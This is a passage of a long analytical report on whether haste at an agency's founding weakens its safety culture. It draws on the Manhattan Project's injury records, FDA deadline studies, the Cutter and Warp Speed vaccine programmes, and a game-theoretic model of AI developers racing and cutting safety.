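# Safety culture in agencies founded after technological shocks: NASA, ARPA, the Manhattan Project and AI institutions

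## What counts as a crisis-born agency, and what counts as safety culture?

A crisis-born agency is a body that a government or an industry sets up within months of a shock, and because of it. The United States started the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in 1942, when its leaders feared that Germany would get the weapon first. In 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the United States created both the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the military, and NASA, the civilian space agency. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes at a similar pace.

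Crisis-born agencies often do dangerous work. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts, and people have argued ever since over how far NASA's hurry caused it. The argument reflects a broader suspicion that an organisation founded in a rush to beat a rival picks up careless habits and keeps them. Testing this requires a way to classify how organisations were founded and to tell careful ones from careless ones.

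### Three kinds of founding

A race shock is an event that makes a government or company fear that a rival is ahead. Sputnik is the standard example, and NASA is the best-known agency founded in response. A harm shock is an accident or injury that makes people demand protection. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December to evaluate its own plants. Deliberately built institutions come out of an inquiry or a long negotiation, without a rival to catch up with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear work, is an example. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, a conference in New York approved its statute in October 1956, and the statute took effect in July 1957.

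Few organizations fit a single category. The nuclear industry's institute was a response to an accident, but its founders also acted on the recommendations of a presidential commission, so it could also count as deliberate. The IAEA took years to negotiate, but those negotiations took place during the Cold War. NASA was less new than its founding date suggests, because it absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an agency from 1915 with its own laboratories and staff. A crisis also does not always produce a careless organization. Naval Reactors, the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, developed during the same Cold War race and has a reputation for strictness. It is safer to ask what prompted each organization's founding, how many months its founders took, and how much of its staff and procedure already existed.

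### Where the term safety culture came from

The term "safety culture" is newer than all of these bodies. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna that August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, used the term in its summary of the meeting, and in 1988 it made the idea a basic principle of managing nuclear plants. The panel later took credit for coining the term, but the sociologist Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, traced an earlier use to an American chemical industry spokesman in 1984.

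IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) gave the first definition of safety culture, describing it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention their significance warrants. It divided the idea into a framework that managers must provide and the response of the staff who work within it. Under this framework, organisations should have enough experienced people to work "without undue haste or pressure", and bonuses should not depend on output alone. Large organisations should also have internal units that monitor safety and report to senior management. The advice about haste is expert judgement, and the panel offered no measurements to support it.

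Under this definition, safety culture is a good thing that an organisation either has or lacks, which makes the definition awkward for comparing organisations. It is better defined neutrally as the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation gives to hazards when they conflict with other goals, so that every agency has a safety culture, good or bad.

### The complaint against it

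The panel admitted in 1991 that there was no consensus on what the term meant. It also expected every manager who read its advice to say they already did all of it. There is still no agreed definition. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists four, which range from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". In the 2018 collection *Safety Cultures, Safety Models*, edited by Gilbert, Journé and colleagues, Frank Guldenmund calls the concept a "God-of-the gaps" that people use to fill the holes in their understanding of unsafe behaviour. In the same book, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues for dropping the term altogether. He accepts "culture" as a description of what a group does but objects to treating it as the cause. If refinery workers ignore procedures, the way the company pays and supervises them explains far more than the claim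 that they have a culture of ignoring procedures.

People also tend to use the term after an accident. Silbey searched databases of newspapers and scholarly journals and found no uses before 1980, 570 in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. None of the thousands of newspaper articles about Three Mile Island mentioned the plant's safety culture. The 1984 spokesman, discussing the gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, suggested that Americans had a sense of safety that other countries might not share. Eight months later a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and federal inspectors then found hundreds of longstanding violations there. Silbey's wider objection is that talk of culture often shifts responsibility onto the lowest-ranking workers and hides conflicts of interest higher up.

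Chernobyl shows how hard it can be to disprove a diagnosis of poor safety culture. In 1986 the advisory panel complained of poor safety culture while largely accepting the Soviet account, which put almost all the blame on operators who had broken the rules. After two later Soviet reports, the panel revised its view in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Some of the rules had never existed. For instance, there was no ban at the time on running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts of heat. The emergency shutdown system also had a design fault that could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core when control rods dropped from their highest position. Engineers had discovered this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The panel now found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, ran and regulated reactors, so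 it still diagnosed poor safety culture even though its account of the accident had changed greatly.

Researchers can survey safety culture before an accident happens, but in two cases the results were a poor guide to what investigators later found. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes a 2013 survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. Thirty-one of its 76 members replied, choosing which of five descriptions best matched their workplace for each of 28 items. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades. The survey had rated the squadron as very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in handling rule-breaking, and the accident investigators named those same two things as causes. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* had earlier compared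 a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with investigations of a very serious incident there in 2004, and found a similar mismatch. Neither comparison includes squadrons or platforms that scored just as well and had no accident, so the word "inversely" in the 2022 paper's title is too strong for this evidence. That paper also cites studies that link workers' views of safety to rates of minor injury.

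### Safety rigour as the yardstick

No one can now survey the chemists of the Manhattan Project, so for agencies founded between 1942 and 1958 the practical course is to study safety rigour, meaning the hazard reviews, tests, independent inspection, power to stop work and accident rates that outsiders can check. Critics of the culture idea also emphasise practices. Hopkins recommends defining culture by a group's collective practices, and Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied organisational accidents, argued that shared practices are the main influence on an organisation's culture. The IAEA panel also proposed judging intangible attitudes by their tangible signs.

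An independent safety authority is a more important sign of safety culture than most. Its members can halt work on safety grounds and do not report to the managers responsible for the schedule. This test is stricter than the one the panel set in 1991, since a unit that reports to senior management may still answer to the person responsible for the deadline.

The usual measure of accident rates is the injury frequency rate, the number of disabling or lost-time injuries per million hours worked. If 1,000 people at a site each work 2,000 hours a year and ten of them suffer such an injury, the site's rate is 5. The rate makes it possible to compare a bomb factory with an ordinary one, and it can be calculated every year, including years without a major accident.

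Rigorous measures of safety culture also have limits. Injury rates mostly count falls, burns and crushed fingers, so a low rate is weak evidence that a rocket will not explode. Written rules also prove little. The IAEA panel found that many of the right requirements existed in Soviet regulations and that nobody enforced them. Some of the best evidence is not public. For example, the American nuclear industry's institute scores each site from 1, the best, to 4, but keeps its evaluations private. Still, claims about whether a review took place or an inspector had the power to stop a test can be proved wrong, unlike most statements about culture.

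### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that haste at an agency's founding lowers safety rigour and that the effect outlasts the emergency. Organisational theorists call this kind of lasting effect imprinting.

The second half of the claim is harder to believe. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) says the attitudes in question should be "relatively stable", so that change tends to be gradual. That would fit the claim, but the report makes stability part of the term's meaning and does not demonstrate it. Hopkins tells a story that points the other way. The oil company Shell, worried by the death rate in Korean shipyards, insisted that a yard building its vessels dismiss managers when workers died, and safety there improved dramatically. This is only one contract, and Hopkins gives no figures. But if habits can change that fast, an agency's first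 year should matter little by its tenth, unless something keeps the old habits going.

Production pressure, the push to meet a schedule or output target, could explain a weak safety culture better than an agency's founding does. If so, a slowly built agency would take the same shortcuts under a hard deadline, and a hurried one would recover once its deadline passed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, includes a "permanent rush culture" among the hazards it draws from the safety literature. A permanent rush would give an agency no such chance to recover.

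Another rival explanation is that the accidents happened because the work was dangerous. Nobody had handled plutonium by the kilogram before the Manhattan Project, and people doing something for the first time will make some mistakes even if they set up their organisation slowly. Kroll and colleagues offer a counterargument. They looked at disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concluded that people knew the hazards beforehand and failed to act on them. But those technologies had been in use for years, so the disasters are weaker evidence about the first years of a new technology, when people are less likely to know the hazards.

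The last rival explanation is age. Rigour may decay in every organisation, whatever its origins, as people get used to small breaches that do no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger accident. Harm shocks do not protect against it. Reason observed that a bad accident can cause dramatic conversions to the "safety faith", but that these often do not last.

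The four explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste at the founding | Hastily founded bodies do worse than slowly founded ones in the same line of work, even decades later | The gap closes soon after the emergency ends |
| Continuing deadlines | Rigour drops when a deadline tightens and recovers when it lifts, whatever the founding | A hastily founded body stays lax long after its deadline has gone |
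| New hazard | Accidents are frequent at first and fall as knowledge grows, in hurried and unhurried bodies alike | Managers knew of the hazard and did nothing, or an unhurried body handled the same new hazard safely |
| Decay with age | Bodies start strict and slacken | Accidents cluster in the early years, or old bodies stay strict |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the best-known cases make them hard to separate. The Manhattan Project had a hurried founding, a wartime deadline and an unfamiliar hazard, so its record, good or bad, fits several rows of the table. Pairs that differ in one respect are more informative, such as two countries that built the same kind of reactor at different speeds, one agency before and after its deadline, or two bodies founded in a hurry, only one of which had a fixed date to meet.

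### Why accident inquiries mislead

Most of what outsiders know about how these agencies work comes from accident inquiries, which happen only after something goes wrong. If, hypothetically, two of ten hastily founded agencies and two of ten slowly founded ones had a disaster, haste would have made no difference to the disaster rate. But investigators of the two hastily founded agencies would find rushed reviews and overruled engineers, and readers of their reports would conclude that haste causes disasters. The other eight may have had the same rushed reviews, but no commission would have investigated them. Kroll and colleagues' conclusion that people knew of the hazards before the great disasters has the same weakness, since nobody has counted the known and neglected hazards that never led to one.

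Inquiries are also best at identifying factors close to the accident. The investigators of the Dutch helicopter accident concentrated on the crew and the movement of the aircraft, so their findings contained nothing on two of the survey's nine indicators: the example that senior staff set, and how the squadron rewarded or punished behaviour. Such an inquiry is a poor source of evidence on the influence of a founding many years earlier, and the absence of that influence from its findings does not show that there was none. Injury statistics and routine inspection reports also cover the years without a major accident.

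## Why might haste at the founding lower safety, and why might it not?

Sociologists have a theory about how careless habits formed at an agency's founding could pass to later staff. Game theorists and researchers on drug regulation have instead studied how continuing races and deadlines affect caution. Some agencies also work badly because rival departments bargained over their design, which can happen whether or not the founding is rushed.

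### Imprinting

The theory of imprinting goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organisations keep many traces of the period in which they began. He asked whether European labour parties would have owed as much to Marxism, or the YMCA as much to Christianity, if they had begun in his own day. Both have since moved far from those origins, so imprints fade even in the standard examples.

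In a 2013 review of the research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting by three elements: an organisation goes through a short sensitive period when its surroundings can easily shape it, it takes on features that reflect those surroundings, and it keeps those features after the surroundings change. For a crisis-born agency, the sensitive period would be its first year or two, when managers write the rules and decide who reports to whom. The surroundings would be a race, with political leaders asking how soon the technology will be ready. If the theory holds, hurried reviews and weak inspectors should persist after the race ends.

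The effects of imprinting differ from those of production pressure only in that they persist after the pressure ends. An agency that skimps on tests in its tenth year while still working to a deadline may simply be responding to the deadline. Marquis and Tilcsik also allowed for sensitive periods later in an organisation's life, during upheavals, which makes the claim about foundings harder to test. On their view, President Kennedy's decision in 1961 to aim for a Moon landing could have shaped NASA as much as its founding three years earlier.

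*Inertia and Public Bureaucracy*, by Naseer and Heine, applies imprinting to government offices and explains the persistence of old habits by inertia, practices that harden into norms, and vested interests. For example, if the founders put the inspectors under the manager responsible for the schedule, that manager gains an interest in keeping that authority, and new engineers learn the arrangement as normal. Skipped checks then become routine through the normalization of deviance. The paper offers a mathematical theory, though, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

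There is some evidence from public bodies, but it concerns matters other than safety. In 1977 Marshall Meyer and Craig Brown reported that local government finance offices in the United States founded after the civil service reforms were more likely, decades later, to hire staff by merit procedures than offices founded before them. Kelman and Hong, in *This Could Be the Start of Something Big*, studied the crime-reduction partnerships that police, councils and other agencies had to form in England and Wales from 1998. The priorities that the first leaders chose affected crime results almost a decade later. Leaders who began by getting the agencies to act together did better than those who began by trying to improve the agencies' attitudes to cooperation.

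If that finding carries over to safety, an agency's first managers would do more good by starting hazard reviews than by urging staff to be vigilant. The finding also suggests that the circumstances of a founding don't fully determine how an agency turns out, since leaders in much the same circumstances chose differently. But all the partnerships began under one law at about the same time, so we can't tell from them whether a slower start would have helped.

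Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed the 63 federal organisations that the United States set up between 1933 and 1936, in President Roosevelt's first term, to deal with the Depression. They call this group "hastily conceived". About 54% lasted no more than 12 years, close to the 49% that the political scientist David Lewis had found in a much larger set of American federal agencies. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Haste does not seem to have shortened these agencies' lives by much, although the researchers did not set out to compare quick foundings with slow ones.

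They did test whether an agency's design in its first two years affected its chances of survival. It did, but the effects reversed with age. Agencies headed by a board or commission ran a higher risk of abolition at first and a lower one after about six and a half years. Agencies outside any existing department showed the same pattern, with the reversal at about five and a half years. Survival is a poor measure of safety, because a careless agency can last a long time, but these agencies' early design did affect them for decades.

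In *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) studied a single social enterprise whose founders left soon after starting it. The staff kept the founders' imprint alive, but its function changed and the organisation took on new imprints as well. This is consistent with the possibility that an agency could outgrow a hurried start.

Imprinting theory also doesn't predict whether a hurried founding will make an agency's safety culture strict or lax. A race brings hurry, but an agency's first director and the industry its staff came from also shape it. Despite Cold War pressure, Naval Reactors took on the habits of Admiral Hyman Rickover, the exacting engineer who ran it for more than three decades. A hurried founding could therefore leave an agency with a lasting strictness about safety.

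### Bargaining over the design

In *Flawed by Design*, Zegart argues that political bargaining handicapped three American bodies of the late 1940s from the start: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which brings together the heads of the armed services, and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Members of Congress had little incentive to build an effective system, and officials in existing departments had the expertise, staying power and motive to weaken new rivals. The Navy's opposition crippled the Joint Chiefs. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments fought to protect their own intelligence services, and the CIA began without the legal authority to do its job. The National Security Council was a by-product of the compromise.

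Some of this evidence supports imprinting. The Joint Chiefs kept their weak design for nearly forty years, and Zegart holds that the CIA's analysis branch never recovered from its origins. But the National Security Council recovered because several presidents used loopholes in the National Security Act of 1947 to rebuild its staff. A bad start lasted longest where nobody found a way to work around it. For a technical agency, the equivalent detail is whether its founding law or charter lets anyone outside the chain of command stop the work. Later reformers may find that power hard to add.

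But the cause Zegart identifies is bargaining, which haste may limit. A slow founding gives rivals more time to remove whatever threatens them, and an independent safety authority would be an obvious target because it can delay other people's projects. A frightened government in a hurry might therefore push through a stronger agency than a calm one could. It might also leave out the safety authority because nobody had time to argue for it. Three agencies are too few to show which happens more often, and Zegart judged them by how well they served the national interest, not by their accidents.

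### What a race does to caution

A race continues after the founding, and game theory gives an exact reason to expect it to reduce caution. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small model of a race between AI developers, and noted that it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each team is randomly given a capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In a disaster, every team gets 0. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care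 who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting safety, because dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, while the gap in capability between two teams can be as large as μ.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they settle on the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, this has two effects.

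- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The extra ε matters only if the team was trailing its best rival by less than ε. The best of the n − 1 rivals has a capability near x with density (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹, and the team itself has density 1/μ there. Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to μ gives 1/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
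- In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and five teams at s = 0.2, so the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

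If two careful teams both start at a safety level of 0.9, either one can cut its safety by 0.01 for a gain of 0.009 and a loss of 0.005. Both therefore do it, and they keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 under total safety to 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins and sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so the closest races are the most dangerous. Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. With μ = 1, the chances of a disaster are as follows.

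| Enmity e | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. So does giving skill more weight in deciding the race (a higher μ), because skimping on safety then gains a team little. Adding teams increases the danger unless each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal.

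The result depends on the strong assumptions that skipping precautions always saves time, that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and that all teams mind losing to a rival equally. The teams also know exactly how much risk they are running and accept it, whereas engineers in a real project often misjudge the risk. An early accident can also delay a real project by more time than the skipped tests saved. The biggest limit for the present question is that the model doesn't carry habits forward, so if enmity fell to zero the teams would return to total safety at once. The model therefore supports the view that continuing pressure lowers safety rigour, but it gives no reason to think that a hurried founding has a lasting effect.

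### Deadlines at the drug regulator

Few studies have directly tested whether deadlines make safety decisions worse. The best known concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews and the FDA commits to timetables. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, with a six-month target for urgent drugs.

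Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why such a timetable could hurt. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the punishment, such as a smaller budget, is quick and certain, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear. An official who weighs the two will lean towards deciding on time. Carpenter and colleagues add that a deadline matters only if it is tighter than the time people would have taken anyway. For example, a 30-minute limit on each essay changes nothing for professors who were spending 15.

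Daniel Carpenter had already tested the idea with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. Later, 14% of the first group and 3% of the second had severe safety problems, meaning that the drug left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

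The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter conceded that his team had missed four or five of the black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures from July 2008. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The first rate was three times the second, down from nearly five times before the correction.

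Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it rests on few cases. If five of the 13 were misclassified, the rate near the deadline would fall from 15% to 9%. That margin is uncomfortably small because both sides admit to having missed warnings.

The 2012 paper covered a longer period and more kinds of trouble, including safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more problems later. Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, they thought the damage happens late in a review, when staff should be settling the label warnings and planning how to manage known risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. With cleaned data and extra control variables, they found the link between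 these approvals and later problems "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study.

The dispute is largely about which drugs end up near a deadline. Reviewers can settle an easy application early, while a drug with worrying side effects takes longer and is decided close to the deadline. Drugs approved at the last minute would then do worse even if the deadline had done no harm. So the drug studies are at best suggestive about whether a deadline lowers the quality of a safety decision. They are also evidence only about production pressure, not about haste at a founding, because the FDA had been regulating drugs for most of a century before Congress gave it these deadlines.

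### What else a crisis brings

Some effects of a race shock should make an agency safer, most obviously the extra money. A crash programme can build two test stands where a normal one would build one, or pay a second team to check the first. In the racing model, money that buys speed makes skimping on safety less useful. The drug law worked partly on this principle. By 2008, company fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent each year on reviewing new drugs, so the agency had more staff to meet the new deadlines.

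Crash programmes also attract excellent people, who may spot hazards that ordinary staff would miss, but they haven't worked together before. A 1994 review of major airline accidents by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that 73% had happened on a crew's first day of flying together. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights such crews make, but it does suggest that skilled people need time to learn to work as a team.

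A new agency can avoid part of this problem by borrowing procedures from an older organisation. The chemical company DuPont brought its own safety rules to the Manhattan Project's plutonium works, much as NASA began with an older agency's staff. A hurried founding tests an organisation much less if it borrows its rules than if its people write them as they go.

High-level attention can help or harm safety. A president who cares about a project can override a department that refuses to release money or specialists for safety work, but usually also wants the project finished. The attention also fades. Boin and colleagues found that closeness to the president protected New Deal agencies from abolition for a little over four years and endangered them afterward, although a second measure of closeness gave a different result. An agency that relies on a patron for its safety budget could lose its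 protection in the same way.

### Two hurried vaccines

Two American vaccine programmes show that the effect of haste on safety depends on which step people hurry. On 12 April 1955 scientists declared Jonas Salk's polio vaccine safe, and the government licensed it the same day. By 25 April there were reports of new polio cases linked to the vaccine. Investigators traced most of the bad doses to Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved manufacturers, which recalled its vaccine on 27 April. Cutter's process for killing the virus had failed, and some doses contained live polio.

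Estimates of the harm vary. *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, on the US National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, gives about 200,000 people infected, 164 paralysed and 10 dead. Offit, in *The Cutter Incident*, estimates that 70,000 people fell ill, while another account with the same title gives 40,000 cases of polio and 200 children with some degree of paralysis.

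The research behind the polio vaccine was substantial, including a 1954 field trial of about 1.8 million children, but the government rushed the move from the trial to mass production. During the trial, the manufacturers, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory had each tested the batches. After licensing, the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own records. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist who tested vaccine samples, had seen monkeys become paralysed after being injected with vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, but her superiors did not act on her warning.

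A hurried founding does not explain the Cutter polio vaccine disaster, since Cutter Laboratories dated from 1897 and the federal government had regulated vaccines since 1902. The rush to release the vaccine was not enough by itself to cause the disaster, because the other manufacturers worked under the same rush and caused far less harm. But it removed the check that would have caught Cutter's mistake. There was also a reason to hurry, as polio struck hardest in summer and the United States had recorded nearly 58,000 cases in 1952.

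The American government announced Operation Warp Speed, its Covid-19 vaccine programme, on 15 May 2020, less than four months after the country's first confirmed case. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. With a budget of about $18 billion, the programme supported several vaccines at once and paid companies to build production lines and make doses while trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would discard the doses and lose the money it had spent on them. Companies normally wait for trial results before they start manufacturing, so this saved months without removing a test.

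The trials stayed large. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people, and Pfizer, which took an advance order from Warp Speed but paid for its own research, enrolled more than 43,000. In Pfizer's trial, 8 people who received the vaccine caught Covid-19, against 162 who received a placebo. In Moderna's, the figures were 11 and 185. The White House had wanted a vaccine authorised before the presidential election on 3 November. But in October 2020 the FDA, which did not report to Warp Speed's managers, told companies it wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months or more after their last dose, which ruled that out. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

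Russia moved faster, registering its Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, named after the satellite, in August 2020 with results from only 76 volunteers. The large trial that followed reported good protection, so the early registration did not end in disaster in this case. Judging hurried programmes only by their accidents would miss risks like this one.

Warp Speed also had safety problems. Trials of 30,000 to 40,000 people are too small to reveal a side effect that affects one person in several hundred thousand. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which the programme had also funded, after six women among nearly seven million recipients developed a rare clotting disorder. By spring 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and the FDA restricted the vaccine's use.

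The closest parallel to Cutter occurred at a Baltimore factory where Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor that the programme had paid to reserve production capacity, was making both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with an ingredient of AstraZeneca's, and the company had to discard enough for up to 15 million doses. The lapse was as basic as Cutter's, but quality tests caught it before the batch left the plant, and the FDA had not yet authorised the factory to supply the public.

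## How safe was the Manhattan Project, and what did its successor inherit?

The Manhattan Project was hurried and dangerous, yet its workers had fewer accidents than workers in most of American industry. People living downwind of its plutonium plant fared worse.

The Army ran the project through the Manhattan District of its Corps of Engineers, under General Leslie Groves, and hired companies and universities to do most of the work. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, also known as the Clinton Engineer Works, separated the kind of uranium used in bombs. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. In January 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over.

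The fullest account of the safety programme is the Manhattan District's own (Manhattan District, 1947). It is part of a secret in-house history that Groves commissioned in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's introduction to the set, *Manhattan District History*. The account contains generous praise for the writers' colleagues, but it also includes the hours, injuries and deaths behind its claims, so readers can check the calculations.

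### How the safety programme worked

The District hired its first safety engineer in August 1942, the month the Army set it up and three months before site preparation began at Oak Ridge. By June 1944 the government's safety staff had 72 people. Half were Army or civilian engineers, and most of the others were clerks or driver examiners.

Contractors did most of the daily safety work. Each prime contractor had to run an accident-prevention programme and was responsible for its subcontractors' accidents. Contractors with 1,000 or more workers, or unusually dangerous work, also had to employ a full-time safety engineer. DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, had 87 safety staff there during construction. The Manhattan District put the cost of the whole safety programme up to June 1945 at about $2.8 million, or a dollar per employee per month.

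The government's safety engineers inspected the sites, reported once or twice a month, and checked whether contractors had fixed the faults reported earlier. A board investigated every fatal accident. The staff also looked for patterns in the accident figures. In January 1944 they noticed that carpenters at Oak Ridge had had 91 accidents and a higher injury rate than construction workers in general, and that a supervisor's failure had contributed to about four in five of the accidents. They wrote a bulletin on the specific mistakes, which contractors used to train the carpenters' foremen.

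Designers also built protection into the machines. One method of separating uranium at Oak Ridge used magnets and large tanks with exposed high-voltage parts inside, and maintenance workers had to climb in. The latest tanks had five guards against electrocution:

- a telephone for asking the control room to shut off the current
- a switch on the front of the tank that released its key only in the off position
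- doors that opened only with that same key
- interlocks that cut the current automatically when the doors opened
- a hook for grounding the electrical parts before anyone entered.

The weak point of the safety programme was that the Manhattan District had no independent safety authority. Safety engineers only advised, and District policy placed full responsibility for safety on the officers in charge of construction or operations, who also had a schedule to meet. The head of the safety staff reported, through an assistant, to the District Engineer, who managed the project under Groves. The District's historians noted with satisfaction that it had never needed to use, or threaten to use, its contractual powers to make a company comply. The history doesn't show whether this was because the companies cooperated or because the safety staff never insisted on anything that would have caused much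 delay.

### What urgency and secrecy did

Construction often went so fast that men worked on four levels of a job at once. The safety staff enforced hard-hat areas, closed floor openings as well as fencing them off, and scheduled dangerous jobs so that they did not take place above other workers. DuPont put up steel at night at its experimental reactor plant, which was very unusual, and had to install enough lighting to do it safely. In these cases haste created hazards, and managers added precautions instead of slowing the work.

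Precautions could even speed up work. One contractor had a crew vacuuming dust from overhead beams in an Oak Ridge plant that had started operating before the builders finished it. When the crew received safety belts and lines, they worked so much faster that the job needed only half as many people.

The laboratories were harder to make safe. To save time and building materials, contractors moved into existing buildings. The University of Chicago housed some of its most important work in an old brick building that had been a brewery and then a stable, and the chemical company Monsanto converted a schoolhouse and a small theatre with greenhouses attached. Manhattan District called the problems of making dangerous work safe in such buildings "almost overwhelming". University laboratories also had little experience of preventing industrial accidents, and their scientists were busy with urgent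 research and used to loose supervision.

Secrecy removed most of the outside checks. The District generally refused entry to state labour inspectors and to the insurers who covered injured workers. Company staff on secret work often lost daily contact with their own firm's safety department. They also could not share what they learned about new hazards, so District inspectors had to carry the information from site to site. The District believed its own inspections made up for this, but state inspectors could not confirm it.

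### The injury record

Between January 1943 and June 1945, people on the project worked 547.9 million hours and suffered 3,879 disabling injuries, and 62 people died. A disabling injury was one that killed a worker, caused permanent disability or kept the worker off the job the next day. The figures for deaths, injuries and hours come from the same table and cover the same period and sites, so they can be used to calculate death and injury rates.

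| January 1943 to June 1945 | Hours worked (millions) | Disabling injuries | Deaths | Injuries per million hours | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction contractors | 345.8 | 2,358 | 54 | 6.82 | 0.16 |
| Plant and laboratory contractors | 185.7 | 1,446 | 7 | 7.79 | 0.04 |
| Government employees | 16.4 | 75 | 1 | 4.58 | 0.06 |
| Total | 547.9 | 3,879 | 62 | 7.08 | 0.11 |

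At 2,000 hours a year, that is one death for about every 4,400 years of work. Wellerstein's *How to die at Los Alamos* (2015) and the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project* both attribute all 62 deaths to Hanford and Oak Ridge. But the table also covers smaller sites from Boston to California, and leaves out only Los Alamos and suppliers on fixed-price contracts.

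The District said its injury rates were 62% below comparable rates in private industry, and the National Safety Council gave it an award in December 1945. The history does not explain the 62% figure, but an appendix estimates that the project had 70% fewer disabling injuries, 60% fewer deaths and 57% fewer lost days than it would have had at the national rates recorded by the Department of Labor. The average of the three is a little over 62%, which may be the source of the figure.

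Private industry is a generous comparison, though. The history also gives rates for other War Department work, which was under similar wartime pressure.

| Injuries per million hours | 1943 | 1944 | January to June 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
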